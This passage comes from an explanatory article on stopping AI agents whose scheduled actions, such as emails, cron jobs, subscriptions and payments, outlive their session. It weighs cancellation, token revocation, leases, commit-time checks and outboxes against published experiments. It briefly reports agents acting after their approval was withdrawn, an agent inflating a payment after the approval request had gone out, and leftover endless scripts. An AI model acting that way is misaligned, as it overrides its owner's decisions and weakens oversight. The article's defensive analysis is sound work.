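Agent schedulers can keep their own entries current. In Nous Research's Hermes, each job's file includes its next run, its last run, the result and the number of completed runs, and the scheduler updates these as the job proceeds. A run can succeed before anyone receives its output, so Hermes marks that stage "delivery_queued" and replaces the status once the outcome is known. If the outcome arrives after a newer run has finished, Hermes adds it to the older run's history and doesn't change the newer run's status. The shop's record should likewise give each scheduled run its own line with its scheduled time, so that if the shop learns on Wednesday that Tuesday's report bounced, it can record the bounce under Tuesday's run.

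None of the shop's five holders updates the record automatically. Some mail providers can notify a web address when they send a message, but someone has to check the bank and the merchant. A small program could repeat the reconciliation every morning. That program would also be a recurring effect, so it would need its own entry with an end date and a responsible person.

A run that fails to happen is harder to notice because it produces no event. The usual remedy is for the job to send a short message to a monitoring service when it finishes. For the report job, the service might alert the owner if no message has arrived by 06:30 on a weekday. The monitor should run on another machine, because a server that is down can't send an alert. The deadline should also allow for how late the holder may start a job. A daily Hermes job can start up to two hours late, so a 06:30 alarm would sometimes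 go off for a job that was about to run.

This kind of alarm catches missed runs but not useless ones. tianpan.co lists several ways a forgotten job can keep running unnoticed. It may use a key that the company has replaced, send mail that bounces to an account nobody reads, or write its results to a dashboard that now belongs to another team. In the last case, every run succeeds. Only someone who knows what the job was for can tell that it no longer serves a purpose, so each entry without an end date needs a review date.

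A good review date for the trial is Friday 18 December, the last working day before the cancel-by time on Sunday. The weekday report and the standing order could both be reviewed on 31 March, since the owner has already added up the costs to that date. A price change should trigger an earlier review. If the merchant raises the fee to $59 from 21 March, the design tool will cost $206 by the end of that month instead of $196, and the shop's total will rise from $1,096 to $1,106.

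### When the responsible person leaves

Suppose the owner puts an employee in charge of the newsletter, and the employee leaves at the end of January. The email and the post have gone out, but the report, the subscription and the standing order continue. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, recommends against tying an agent's management to a single user and calls for a defined process for transferring ownership. When an organisation retires an agent, it should also transfer or shut down whatever the agent owns. The paper is about companies with central login systems, but a small shop will have to do the same by hand.

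The final reconciliation should come before the removal of any credentials. Slack lists scheduled messages only for the token that scheduled them, and it returns an error if someone has revoked that token. An administrator who deletes the agent's access first can therefore no longer list the messages the agent left pending.

Besides the entries, the new person then needs the merchant login, access to the agent's mailbox, and permission to view the server's cron table and the bank's list. A reasonable test of the handover is whether they can find each item in its holder's list. They should also confirm that they want each effect to continue, since otherwise the record just names a new person for a subscription that nobody chose. Only 20% of organisations have a formal process for retiring API keys (the passwords that programs use) when people leave, according to a figure that tianpan.co repeats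 from an unclear source. Most small businesses probably have no such process for scheduled jobs either.

### A sealed report or a live list?

The agent's record at 10:40 can be sealed so that any change can be detected, or it can become a list that is updated each time a scheduled action runs. These two kinds of record serve different purposes.

| Question | Sealed report | Live list |
|---|---|---|
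| What did the agent tell the owner on 7 December? | Answers it | Later edits may have replaced the answer |
| What is still pending today? | Only if nothing has changed | Answers it, as of the last check |
| What will it cost to 31 March after the price rise? | $1,096, which is out of date | $1,106 |
| Main weakness | Goes stale | Someone can change it without trace |

A common way to seal a record is to add a hash of its text. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues include the previous row's hash in each row, so that altering an old row breaks the chain. They caution that this doesn't stop an authorised person from rewriting both the rows and the hashes. Giving a copy of the latest hash to someone else, such as the shop's accountant, makes such rewriting much harder.

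In a dispute over the $49, the sealed report would show whether the agent mentioned the charge before the cancel-by time. It proves only what the agent reported, so if the agent was wrong at 10:40, the report preserves the error. The live list is for everyday use, when the owner wants to know what to cancel.

The shop can have both by leaving the 10:40 report untouched and adding a dated line for each change, such as "10 December, 09:04: message 4471 sent, seen in the provider's sent folder". Software can then compile the current list from the report and the added lines. With five entries, a spreadsheet is enough, as long as people add new rows instead of editing old ones.

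## Does stopping the agent cancel what it scheduled?

At noon on Wednesday 9 December the owner decides to drop the launch and stops the agent. This cancels none of the scheduled tasks, because the agent finished its work on Monday. On Thursday at 09:00 the mail provider will send the newsletter and the social network will publish the post. The server, the merchant and the bank will also carry out the tasks the agent set up with them.

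Stopping the agent works better for jobs in its own scheduler, but often it only pauses them. If the agent had put the newsletter into OpenClaw's scheduler, shutting down the Gateway on Wednesday would keep it from going out on Thursday. But OpenClaw stores its jobs and catches up on missed one-time jobs, so the newsletter could go out the next time somebody started the software. Stopping the agent can also trigger an action, as in Lu's example of a program that acts when the agent stops sending its regular signal.

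Even if the owner ends the agent's processes, cancels its task and revokes its tokens, the email it scheduled will still go to 1,200 customers.

### Ending the process

An agent's software often starts other programs, which may keep running after the agent ends. ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* (2026) describes a small framework that starts each shell command in a process group, a set of programs that the operating system can end together. When the user presses stop, the framework signals the whole group to exit and, after a short wait, kills any programs still running. Its test starts a real program, interrupts it and checks that it no longer exists, because an agent's status can read "cancelled" while the program is still running.

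A stop of this kind would probably have ended the two endless scripts that Ash left behind in the study by Shapira and colleagues, unless the scripts had moved to a group of their own. It would not affect the shop's weekday report, because cron starts that script outside the agent's group and the script isn't running at noon on Wednesday.

If the agent is still working, the timing of the stop matters. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, the documentation for another framework, lists three ways to cancel: immediately, after the model's current reply, or after all current tool calls. Waiting for the tool calls ensures that their effects are complete. If the owner had pressed stop at 10:25 on Monday, while the agent was submitting the trial form, waiting would have let the sign-up finish and set up the $49 charge. An immediate stop could have cut the connection just after the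 form reached the merchant, leaving a subscription with no confirmation in the agent's log.

### Effects that arrive after a run is "cancelled"

In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested how six open-source agent frameworks handle a stop in the middle of a tool call. Each test is a small program without a language model. It starts a tool, cancels the run or lets a deadline pass while the tool is working, and then checks a log to see whether the tool still took effect. Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure.

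| Framework | Run cancelled while a tool is working | Deadline passes while a tool is working |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Effect happens afterwards | Effect happens afterwards |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect happens afterwards | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect happens afterwards | Effect happens afterwards |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect happens afterwards | No late effect; refuses deadlines for tools it can't interrupt |
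| CrewAI | Effect happens afterwards | Effect happens, and the timeout error appears only after it |
| LangGraph.js | Effect happens afterwards | Effect happens afterwards |

For the five Python frameworks, the cancellation results apply to tools that run on a worker thread, which Python can't simply interrupt. Three of those frameworks stopped the same tool cleanly when it was written as asynchronous code, which the main program can interrupt at regular points. Whether "cancel" works can therefore depend on how the developer wrote the tool, which the user never sees. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework have no deadline setting for a whole run, so Khan imposed one from outside.

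Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for running long processes reliably. A task that regularly reported back received the cancellation and had no effect. Without those reports, the same task carried out its effect after the caller had received notice of the cancellation.

These tests prove that late effects can occur in the versions Khan used, but they don't measure how often. Khan also gathered 13 public incident reports, some of them about failed cancellations, so the problem does reach real users. Each late effect came from a tool that was already working when the stop arrived, so a single stop usually lets only one action through. (Khan's main finding concerns approvals. In the five frameworks that can pause for a person's approval, another action running in parallel went ahead during the pause.)

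One late action can schedule a newsletter. If the owner had pressed stop at 10:20 on Monday, the agent's app could have shown "cancelled" while the mail provider accepted the email for Thursday. A cancelled session probably ends without a closing report, so the record would have no entry for the email. Checking the holders' lists is therefore more important after a cancelled session than after a completed one.

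Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every outside action has to pass through. Once somebody cancels a run, the gate blocks any further action from it. It blocked every violation in Khan's tests, but this depends on no action being able to bypass it. The gate could have blocked the newsletter's scheduling request if somebody had cancelled the run first. Once the request has passed, the gate can't stop Thursday's mailing, because the provider sends the emails without going through it.

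### Cancelling the task

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which agents call tools on other systems. Under its rules for cancelling a request (Model Context Protocol, *Cancellation*, 2026), the system that received the request should stop working on it, but may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it. Network delays may also make the cancellation arrive too late.

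These rules apply only to requests that appear, from the agent's side, to be still in progress. Scheduling the newsletter took perhaps a second on Monday morning, so by Wednesday there is no request to cancel. To withdraw the email, the agent has to send a new request to delete message 4471, which it can do only if its mail tool has a delete function.

Two of the rules make late effects harder to find. When a request times out, the agent's software should cancel it and stop waiting, and it should ignore any reply that arrives after a cancellation. In the duplicate newsletter case, the reply to the timed-out request would contain the identifier of the scheduled email. Software that followed the rules would discard that reply, so the owner would have to find the duplicate in the provider's list without the identifier.

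For longer work, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can create a task with its own identifier, which the agent can use to check progress or request cancellation. According to the protocol's documentation, the server acknowledges the request but "is not obligated to stop the work", so the task may still finish normally. The July 2026 version of the protocol removed the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. Software that has lost a task's identifier can therefore no longer use the protocol to find the task and cancel it.

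Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol through which one agent passes work to another, similarly specifies only an attempt to cancel, as Zhu and Wang note. They defend this design because remote work may already be past the point where it can be undone. The effect of cancelling also depends on how far the work has got. A system can usually discard a task it has not yet accepted. An accepted task may already have put items in a queue, a running task may have passed credentials to other programs, and a nearly finished task may complete before the cancellation reaches it.

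### Revoking the token

Many services let an account holder revoke a single token. Once the change reaches every system that checks the token, new requests using it fail. This stops a runaway agent from scheduling more emails, which closing the window or cancelling the task does not guarantee.

Zhu and Wang list what can remain after a revocation: other credentials derived from the token, stored copies of the permission, work that a service has already accepted, and effects that never depended on the token. The newsletter is work the provider has already accepted. The agent used its token on Monday, so revoking it on Wednesday won't stop Thursday's send unless the provider checks the permission again first. Revoking the token doesn't affect the weekday report, because the report doesn't use it.

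Revocation can fail even for new requests. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested revocation on 16 rented computers. Eight were gateways, which sit between an agent and its tools and allow or block each call. A login server sent each revocation to two receivers, which each passed it to four gateways. In every round, the researchers revoked a permission and then sent 225 calls that would each change a file or a database.

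When the revocation reached all eight gateways, they denied all 225 calls. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still confirmed and stored the revocation, so the login server had no sign of trouble, but the four gateways let 112 calls through, and all 112 made their changes. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of 16 computers. About half the calls got through because the test assigned 112 of the 225 to those four gateways, so that share is not an estimate of how often revocations fail.

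A separate experiment used a live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, older model, for ten tasks with files and databases. The researchers revoked its permission just after its first tool call. In 20 runs where the revocation reached the gateways, they denied all 31 of the agent's further calls. In 20 runs where it did not, the agent made 344 further calls, and 16 of the runs changed files or databases, 145 times in total. Only 4 of all 60 runs passed the benchmark's check, so the experiment shows what an agent can still change after a failed revocation but provides little evidence about useful work.

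Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer of the permission records the revocation.
2. The issuer's system puts a notice in its queue.
3. The receiver confirms that the notice has arrived.
4. The receiver stores the notice.
5. Every gateway blocks the permission and confirms this.
6. No effect gets through any of the gateways during a fixed period afterwards.

The researchers prove that nobody can tell from the first four stages whether the revocation worked. Two cases can have identical evidence up to stage four, even though the notice reaches every gateway in the first case, while in the second one gateway never gets it and lets a call through. A program that sees only those stages has to give the same answer in both cases, so if it declares success, it is wrong in the second. In eight test cases, a rule that declared success at stage four was wrong seven times,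 and a rule that waited for stage five was wrong five times. The full rule made no mistakes, but the researchers ran this comparison after the fact on cases they had designed for their own software.

All of these experiments concern calls an agent makes after revocation. The shop's agent made its calls on Monday and the holders accepted them, so even a revocation that passed all six stages on Wednesday would leave the five effects in place.

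### The effect frontier

A stop has to act at a place where it can still prevent the effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, calls the last such place the effect frontier and traces a chain of five links that leads through it. For the newsletter, the links are:

| Link | In the newsletter case |
|---|---|
| Grant | The owner lets the agent use the shop's mail account |
| Authorisation | On Monday the provider accepts the request to schedule the email |
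| Work that carries the authorisation | Message 4471, stored at the provider |
| Effect frontier | On Thursday the provider releases the emails |
| Effect | 1,200 customers receive the newsletter |

Revoking the agent's token prevents new authorisations but doesn't affect message 4471. Under Santos-Grueiro's definition, an authorisation has ended only when nobody can issue a new one and no earlier one can still lead to an effect that the account's owner would reject.

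NATS and Kafka, two systems that pass messages between programs, illustrate the difference. In NATS, an administrator can purge stored messages. Santos-Grueiro let NATS deliver a message to a program, paused the program before it could act, and purged the store. All three counters for stored and waiting messages then read zero, but the program still published its result when it resumed, in all 30 trials. NATS worked as documented, because a purge doesn't recall messages NATS has already delivered. When the purge waited for the program to finish before reporting success, no result appeared after that report in any of 30 trials.

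The Kafka tests removed a program's permission to write. Kafka confirmed the removal, but in all ten trials one server had not yet applied it and let a write through. Santos-Grueiro then waited until every server had applied the change. A write that the test had paused after it passed the permission check still went into Kafka's log. It was a mistake to treat the permission check as the final step, because the write itself came later.

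The repair, called Effect Fence, keeps a list of writes that have passed the check and are still under way. Removing a permission blocks new writes under it, and the system reports success only when every server has applied the change and the list is empty. With Effect Fence, all ten permitted writes went through and none of the ten forbidden ones did. The full version lowered throughput by 15% to 19% in the test installation.

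Santos-Grueiro deliberately delayed the work, chose the systems for their variety and did not estimate how common such gaps are. One person wrote both the models and the tests. In ordinary use, the gap between a permission check and a write in Kafka is probably very short. For the newsletter it is three days, so a revocation can easily come too late without any unlucky timing.

The frontier can be later than the owner's cancel-by time. The merchant could call off the charge at any point before it charges the card on 21 December, but the owner's ability to stop it may end the day before.

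An agent may be unable to cancel what it set up because its tools lack the necessary control. For each of 20 operations, Santos-Grueiro checked whether one safety control in the service's own interface carried over to the tool offered to agents. The tool kept the control unchanged in 11 cases and left it out, weakened it or moved it to a different point in the process in the other nine. A mail tool that can schedule a message may likewise have no way to delete one.

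### The cut and the fence

Zhu and Wang start from a counterexample in which stopping an agent does not cancel the work it scheduled. The agent's task leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with a provider, and a remote worker program will later turn the reservation into a real effect. The operator cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees its process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the worker can still carry out the effect. The operator would be wrong to conclude from those three observations that the work had stopped.

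Deleting everything connected to the agent would also be wrong, because the worker may serve another customer whose permission is still valid. If the shop's accountant had separately asked for the weekday report, dropping the launch should not end the report. Zhu and Wang allow work to continue only if it explicitly switches to another valid permission, rather than just changing a label, and that permission covers the same work and doesn't depend on the withdrawn one.

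The method has two main parts, a cut and a fence. The cut is a single permanent entry that retires the original permission. After that, nobody can issue or extend anything under it. Work that already has the permission can still go ahead, so every system that could carry out an effect also needs a fence, which rejects any attempt that relies on the retired permission. Each attempt accepted before the fence went up needs a receipt.

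Messages between systems need separate treatment. One system can correctly report an empty outbox just before it sends a message, and another an empty inbox just before the message arrives. Let *T* be the set of handovers recorded at the cut, *O* the set that the senders report, and *B* the set with a known end, meaning that the other side accepted them, a fence rejected them or they expired. The method requires

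*O* = *T* = *B*

with every handover matched by its identifier. Matching totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The result is one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means complete evidence shows that the retired permission can't cause any new effect. "Not quiescent" means somebody has found an open path, such as a scheduled message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing and no open path is known. Waiting longer never turns "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" into "quiescent". A "quiescent" verdict doesn't mean that anybody has undone earlier effects, or that the agent has stopped working for other people.

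To test the method, Zhu and Wang wrote a program in which a separate worker process schedules an effect and the controlling program then tries to stop it. The worker confirms the cancellation before it attempts the effect. The effect still went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in a run with a cut but no fence. Both runs with a cut and a fence rejected it, as did two further runs, one after a restart and one with a process that had started before the cut. All 17 cases, which also covered lost evidence and messages in transit, gave the results Zhu and Wang expected. A checking program they wrote separately agreed on all 17 and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately altered.

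The 17 matches mainly show that the software follows its own design, since the same two people wrote the cases, the expected results and the checker. The comparison between runs is more informative, because the worker had scheduled the same effect in each run and only the fence stopped it. The effects were entries in a local file, and no real mail provider, bank or merchant took part. Zhu and Wang tested only cancellation and the cut, and they support their conclusions about process exit and token revocation by argument.

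Like Khan's and Santos-Grueiro's papers, theirs is a preprint, and in all three the researchers tested their own remedies. This is a strong reason for caution about whether the remedies would work in ordinary use, but it casts much less doubt on the claim that a confirmed stop can leave an effect pending. One real example is enough to show that, and the NATS, Kafka and framework tests each ran on software that people use.

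### Verdicts for the shop's five effects

None of the five effects could be judged "quiescent" by Zhu and Wang's strict standard, because no holder issues the signed evidence that the method requires. The verdicts are still useful if the owner accepts a holder's own list as evidence. Suppose by Wednesday at noon the owner has ended the agent's processes, cancelled its task and revoked its tokens.

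| Pending effect | Verdict after those steps | What the owner has to do at the holder | Verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to customers | Not quiescent: the provider lists message 4471 | Delete the message | Quiescent, if the list stays empty |
| Social media post | Not quiescent: the network lists post 2093 | Delete the post | Quiescent, if the list stays empty |
| Weekday report | Not quiescent: the line is in the cron table | Delete the line | Quiescent, if no run is under way |
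| Design tool | Not quiescent: the account page shows a charge on 21 December | Cancel on the account page | Indeterminate |
| Standing order | Not quiescent: the bank lists order 118 | Cancel the order | Quiescent, once the bank confirms |

The lists have to stay empty because a delayed request from Monday could still arrive. If the provider checks the token on arrival, it should reject the late request because the token has been revoked.

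The owner can be most confident about whether the weekday report will still run, because they control everything from the cron table to the script. The bank's confirmation is good evidence about the standing order, because the bank both keeps the list of orders and makes the payment.

The verdict on the design tool remains "indeterminate" even after a successful cancellation. The merchant's page may say "cancelled", but the owner can't look into the billing system or place a fence in front of the charge, and blocking the card doesn't reliably stop it. Zhu and Wang prove that when a holder offers neither a complete list nor an enforceable fence, no one can always reach the right verdict from the remaining evidence, so "indeterminate" is the only safe answer. Most merchants do honour a cancellation, and the owner can reasonably rely on one, but should keep the confirmation and check the card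 statement after 21 December. Whether the shop would still owe money is a separate legal question.

The order of the steps matters if the agent is still working. Zhu and Wang retire the permission first, so that nothing new appears during clean-up. With today's services, revoking a token first can hide the items that need deleting, as it does with Slack's scheduled messages. A sensible order is to end the agent's processes, use the tokens to list and delete pending items, and then revoke the tokens. The last step is to check each holder's list again from the owner's account, wherever that account shows the items. If an attacker may control the agent, the owner should revoke the tokens at once and work from the record, because new payments or messages would do more harm than an incomplete list.

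## What limits can be put on effects that outlive the session?

On Wednesday the owner had to clean up at five holders because nothing the agent set up on Monday had limits set in advance. Bucci, in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, uses the term "standing grant" for a permission without a defined end. Such permissions pile up and outlast the reasons for them. Bucci argues that a permission should end when its justification does, and that an expiry date is only a practical aid that limits how long a stale permission can do damage. On this view the newsletter lost its permission at noon on Wednesday, when the owner dropped the launch, but the mail provider received no notice.

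### Asking before anything outlives the session

The simplest limit is to require a person's approval for anything the agent leaves behind. The agent's software can ask before each call that sets up a later effect, or it can list everything pending before the session closes and delete whatever the owner doesn't confirm.

The shop's owner would have had to answer three questions on Monday: how long the report should run, how long the bank should keep paying, and whether $49 a month from 21 December was acceptable. The email and the post would have needed no question because the owner had asked for both.

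The rule works only if the software recognises that a call will have a later effect. That is easy for a function named "schedule email". The trial sign-up is a series of clicks in a browser, so the software would have to rely on the agent to notice the renewal terms. But the agents in *SusBench* acted correctly on hidden information less than half the time. The models tested by Chen and colleagues often counted silence as agreement, and the software must not do the same.

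An owner who controls the machine can enforce the rule without the agent's help. If the agent works in a temporary virtual machine, the owner can delete the machine afterwards, along with every script and cron line in it. On a permanent server, an administrator can usually bar the agent's user account from the `crontab` command, and the owner would then have to install the weekday report by hand. Neither measure applies to the other four holders.

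### Leases

A lease is a permission that ends at a set time unless somebody renews it. Gray and Cheriton described the idea in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent across computers. A computer may rely on its copy of a file only while its lease lasts. Before changing the file, the server gets the agreement of every computer with a current lease or waits for the leases to run out. A crashed computer can't agree, but it delays the change only until its lease expires. Leases suit agents because an agent whose session has ended, like a crashed computer, can't clean up after itself.

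Recent proposals apply leases to an agent's permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) limits each permission's lease to *L*/*w*, where *L* is a constant and *w* is a weight that rises with risk. With *L* at 60 minutes, the agent may hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. The issuer withdraws the permission when the lease expires, whether or not the agent cooperates, and withdraws all extra permissions if the agent uses up its budget.

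*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) limits each lease to a goal, a phase of the task, a set of resources, certain types of effect and a maximum number of protected actions. One lease counts as narrower than another only if it is no wider on any of these five limits. For the shop, a lease could allow the agent to schedule one email and one post, for the newsletter launch only.

Like a revoked token, an expired lease of either kind would have left Thursday's newsletter in place. To limit a pending effect, the lease has to apply to the effect itself. This is possible for two of the shop's five:

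- **The weekday report.** Cron has no end date, but the report script can start by reading one from a file and exit if the date has passed. Cron would still start the script every weekday, but no report would go out after 31 March unless somebody had changed the date.
- **The standing order.** If the bank accepts an end date, the owner can make 1 March 2027 the last payment and extend the order later.

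The owner can turn the design tool subscription into a lease only if the merchant sells a fixed term that doesn't renew.

The drawback of a lease is that it has to be renewed. If the agent can renew it alone, the effect may continue forever, so a person should decide whether to renew it, or renewal should depend on the original reason still holding. For example, the report's end date could move forward by a month each time the shop sends a newsletter. If the owner stopped sending the newsletter, the report would end within about a month.

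### Checking permission at the moment of firing

A lease can still be valid after the owner has changed their mind. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, which checks permission at the last possible moment. The check takes place in the "sink", the component that makes the effect final, and the check and the effect form a single step that nothing can interrupt. The sink requires five things, which for the newsletter could be:

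| Condition | Meaning on Thursday at 09:00 |
|---|---|
| A live grant | The owner's approval still stands |
| Current premises | Facts behind the approval, such as the prices, have not changed |
| Completed dependencies | Earlier steps, such as proofreading, are finished |
| An exact match | The text and the 1,200 recipients are the ones the owner approved |
| An eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this launch |

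All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose the owner approves one version of the text on Monday and a corrected version on Tuesday, then withdraws Tuesday's approval while the corrected text stays in place. If the sink checked separately whether any approval was live and whether anybody had approved the current text, both checks would pass, even though no live approval covers the email about to go out.

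Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for related faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. These faults have all since been fixed. In 12 cases, the product did something that the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after a change that should have ended it. In one of these, OpenClaw ran a queued action even though the operator had tightened the rules after it was queued. Since 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, they don't show how common such faults are across products.

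Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 simulated tasks, such as updating a ticket, and were told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. Without any signal of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, those counts fell to 1 and 0. With only a tool for checking the status, GPT used it in almost every run and completed the task without authority in 2, while Sonnet used it in a third of its runs and did so in 22. An agent whose session is over neither receives notices nor checks the status, so only a check at the sink would help with the shop's effects.

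The position of the check matters. Santos-Grueiro ran 12 unauthorised and 12 authorised cases on three simulated systems, with different defences:

| Defence | Unauthorised effects, out of 12 | Authorised effects, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 12 | 12 |
| A check of the affected resource just before the call | 9 | 12 |
| A full check inside the sink | 0 | 12 |

The zero is partly a result of the design, because the sink and the scoring applied the same rule. The nine failures are more informative. In three of them, the permission disappeared after the check but before the effect.

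An agent can continue its task after a refusal. In a separate test, three models had to publish code after somebody secretly withdrew the approval. Without a check on the approval, they published in all 12 runs. With the check, none of the 12 releases went through. In 11 of those runs, the agent instead published to a test site for which it had separate approval, as its instructions had suggested.

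The check added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds. Access to the sink is a harder requirement, because the guarantee doesn't cover effects that bypass it. For the newsletter, the sink belongs to the mail provider. The owner could instead keep the email on the shop's server, where a small program would check a file at 09:00 on Thursday and ask the provider to send the email only if the file contained the word "go". The owner could cancel on Wednesday by changing that word. But if the server were down at 09:00, nobody would get the newsletter.

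When one service keeps the approvals and another carries out the effect, Santos-Grueiro's method issues a single-use permit with a short expiry. Revoking the approval doesn't cancel the permit, so the effect can still happen until the permit expires. A window of a few seconds would be harmless for a newsletter, but if a permit were issued on Monday for an effect on Thursday, revoking the approval in between wouldn't stop it.

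### Holding effects until somebody approves the task

Another approach keeps the agent's requests from reaching the holders until the task is finished. *Cordon* puts local file changes in a separate copy, which the agent can read as if they were real, and holds outgoing actions in a queue called an outbox. At the end it examines the task as a whole, then either applies the file changes and releases the actions or discards everything. Each human approval covers one object, one action, one destination and one time window.

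An agent without protection caused the harmful effect in all 45 test workflows that contained a risky step. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 before the effect happened, and *Cordon* stopped all 45. The researchers built both the workflows and the imitations. The risks they tested were leaked secrets, changes to sensitive files and mass deletions, so the result doesn't show how well *Cordon* would handle a forgotten subscription. Approving every risky workflow raised the average task time by 22.7%, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

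*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) adds a signed log and releases a held effect only after the log contains the decision that permits it. If a person has to decide and does not answer by the deadline, the system refuses. Under that rule, the newsletter would not be sent if the owner could not be reached before Thursday.

An outbox would have shown the shop's owner all five requests together at 10:40 on Monday, before any holder had received one. But an outbox suits only effects that no later step depends on. The agent needed the design tool to make the newsletter, and a sign-up waiting in a queue doesn't produce a working account. An outbox also can't stop a request after releasing it, so if the owner had approved the newsletter on Monday, it would have been too late to stop it there when the owner changed their mind on Wednesday.

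Delivery from the outbox can also go wrong. Arslan acknowledges that *Janus* may deliver a call twice if the receiving tool crashes during the release. *Janus* stores an idempotency key for each effect, but the part that calls the tool doesn't pass the key on, so the tool can't recognise the repeat. *Cordon* doesn't resend unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed, so it could leave a newsletter unsent until somebody investigated.

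Arslan also found a flaw in how *Janus* matched approvals to actions. An agent asked a person to approve a payment of 100, then changed the amount to 1,000,000 while the request was still open, and *Janus* applied the person's approval to the new amount. The audit found nothing wrong because each record was valid by itself. Later reviews found five ways around Arslan's first fix. For the newsletter, "yes, send it" is similarly weak unless the approval is tied to the exact text, recipients and time.

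In an experiment with 50 loan applications, the model never exceeded a €5,000 limit when it was in the prompt, but approved six loans above it when it was missing. A plain agent paid all six. The version with *Janus* paid none, because a separate program compared each amount with the limit. Arslan points out that a plain agent with the same simple check would also have paid none. In this experiment, *Janus* relied on the agent's software to obey refusals and didn't hold the payments itself.

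### Caps on rate and spending

A cap limits an agent's activity even when no one knows which job is at fault. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents that by default allows 20 self-started work cycles and 500,000 tokens an hour. When an agent reaches either limit, the scheduler skips its jobs until the hourly window moves on. The defaults therefore allow at most 480 of these cycles and 12 million tokens a day. Brady ran the system with one operator for 23 days, which is too little to show whether the defaults are well chosen.

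Caps catch fast mistakes much better than slow ones. According to the preprint by Shapira and colleagues, the exchange between the agents Ash and Flux used about 60,000 tokens in total. That is 12% of what *Springdrift* allows in one hour. The shop's report runs once a day and would never come near the limit.

Skipping jobs can also mean skipping one that should run. If a faulty loop used up the hour's 20 cycles by 08:55, the scheduler could skip a job due to send the newsletter at 09:00. *HiveMind* (2026) reduces this risk by running tasks in order of priority. It warns an agent at 85% of its token limit, then saves the agent's state and stops the agent at 100%. Stopping an agent like the shop's partway through a task could leave an email scheduled without a closing report that mentions it.

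A cap also has to be low enough to take effect. *Bounded Loops* (2026) sets an agent's time limit at *m* × 90 seconds + *r*, where *m* is the maximum number of attempts and *r* is time reserved for handing over the work. With three attempts and a 60-second reserve, the limit would be 330 seconds. The 90 seconds is the 75th percentile of measured turn times, rounded up. The 75th percentile was 72.5 seconds in both measurement runs, while the slowest turn rose from 177.6 to 270.6 seconds. A limit based on the slowest turn would never have stopped a run before it reached the maximum number of attempts.

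By the same reasoning, a $500 monthly limit on the shop's card would not stop the design tool's charge, which nobody accepted. Even a $49 limit for that merchant would let it through.

### Cancelling a trial at sign-up

With the design tool, the agent can prevent the charge without new software by cancelling the trial straight after signing up, while it still has the login and can read the merchant's messages. Many merchants let customers use the rest of a trial they have cancelled. The agent could then report: "The trial ends on 21 December and will not renew. To keep the tool, subscribe for $49 a month." If the owner forgets about it, the trial ends without a charge.

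Some merchants end access as soon as the customer cancels, so the agent should read the terms first. If canceling would end access to the tool immediately, the agent can set a reminder before the cancellation deadline instead. The owner could also lose designs stored in the account when the trial ends, so the agent should export them before Monday's session closes.

Whether a single-use card offers the same protection depends on what the card issuer counts as a use. If the merchant's $0 card check at sign-up counts, the $49 charge on 21 December fails. Otherwise, that charge is the first use and goes through. A card with a $1 limit, or one that the owner can freeze after sign-up, is safer, but merchants may refuse such cards. A failed payment also doesn't cancel the subscription.

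### When stopping does more harm

Every limit that stops an effect by default will sometimes stop one that the shop needs. If the server's nightly backup had a 90-day lease that nobody renewed, the owner might not learn that the backups had stopped until a disk failed. If the $300 standing order pays the rent, an end date of 1 March means a missed payment in April. Checks can also be faulty. In April 2026, a bug in *Springdrift* made its output check reject every response, including one-word acknowledgements.

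Whether silence should stop an effect depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that nobody wants the effect any more, *c* the cost of an unwanted firing and *d* the cost of missing a wanted one. If the owner doesn't answer, stopping is cheaper on average when

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *d*, or *p* > *d* / (*c* + *d*)

For the design tool, *c* is $49. If signing up again later would cost the owner $10 worth of trouble, the subscription should stop on silence whenever *p* is above 17%. For a backup, an unneeded run might cost five cents. If there is a one in 400 chance of needing that night's copy, and the copy would save $2,000, a missed run costs $5 on average. The backup should then stop on silence only if *p* is above 99%. These figures are invented, but the two thresholds would stay far apart even if the figures had large errors.

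Bucci accepts that a system may continue without confirmed permission in some cases, such as emergencies or when refusing would do more harm than continuing. The designers should choose and justify those exceptions in advance. Bucci also stresses that the person who gave the permission may be unable to renew or withdraw it. A scheduler cannot distinguish an owner in hospital from one who has lost interest, so if permission to pay the rent expires unless renewed, a second person needs to be able to renew it.

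Approvals also burden the owner. Asking before every firing would mean 91 questions by 31 March, 82 of them about the report. Bucci warns that people who face too many uniform requests grant broad permission to make the requests stop. Checks should therefore depend on the consequences. A single message at the end of each month, covering the report, the subscription and the standing order, would reduce the total to four questions by the same date.

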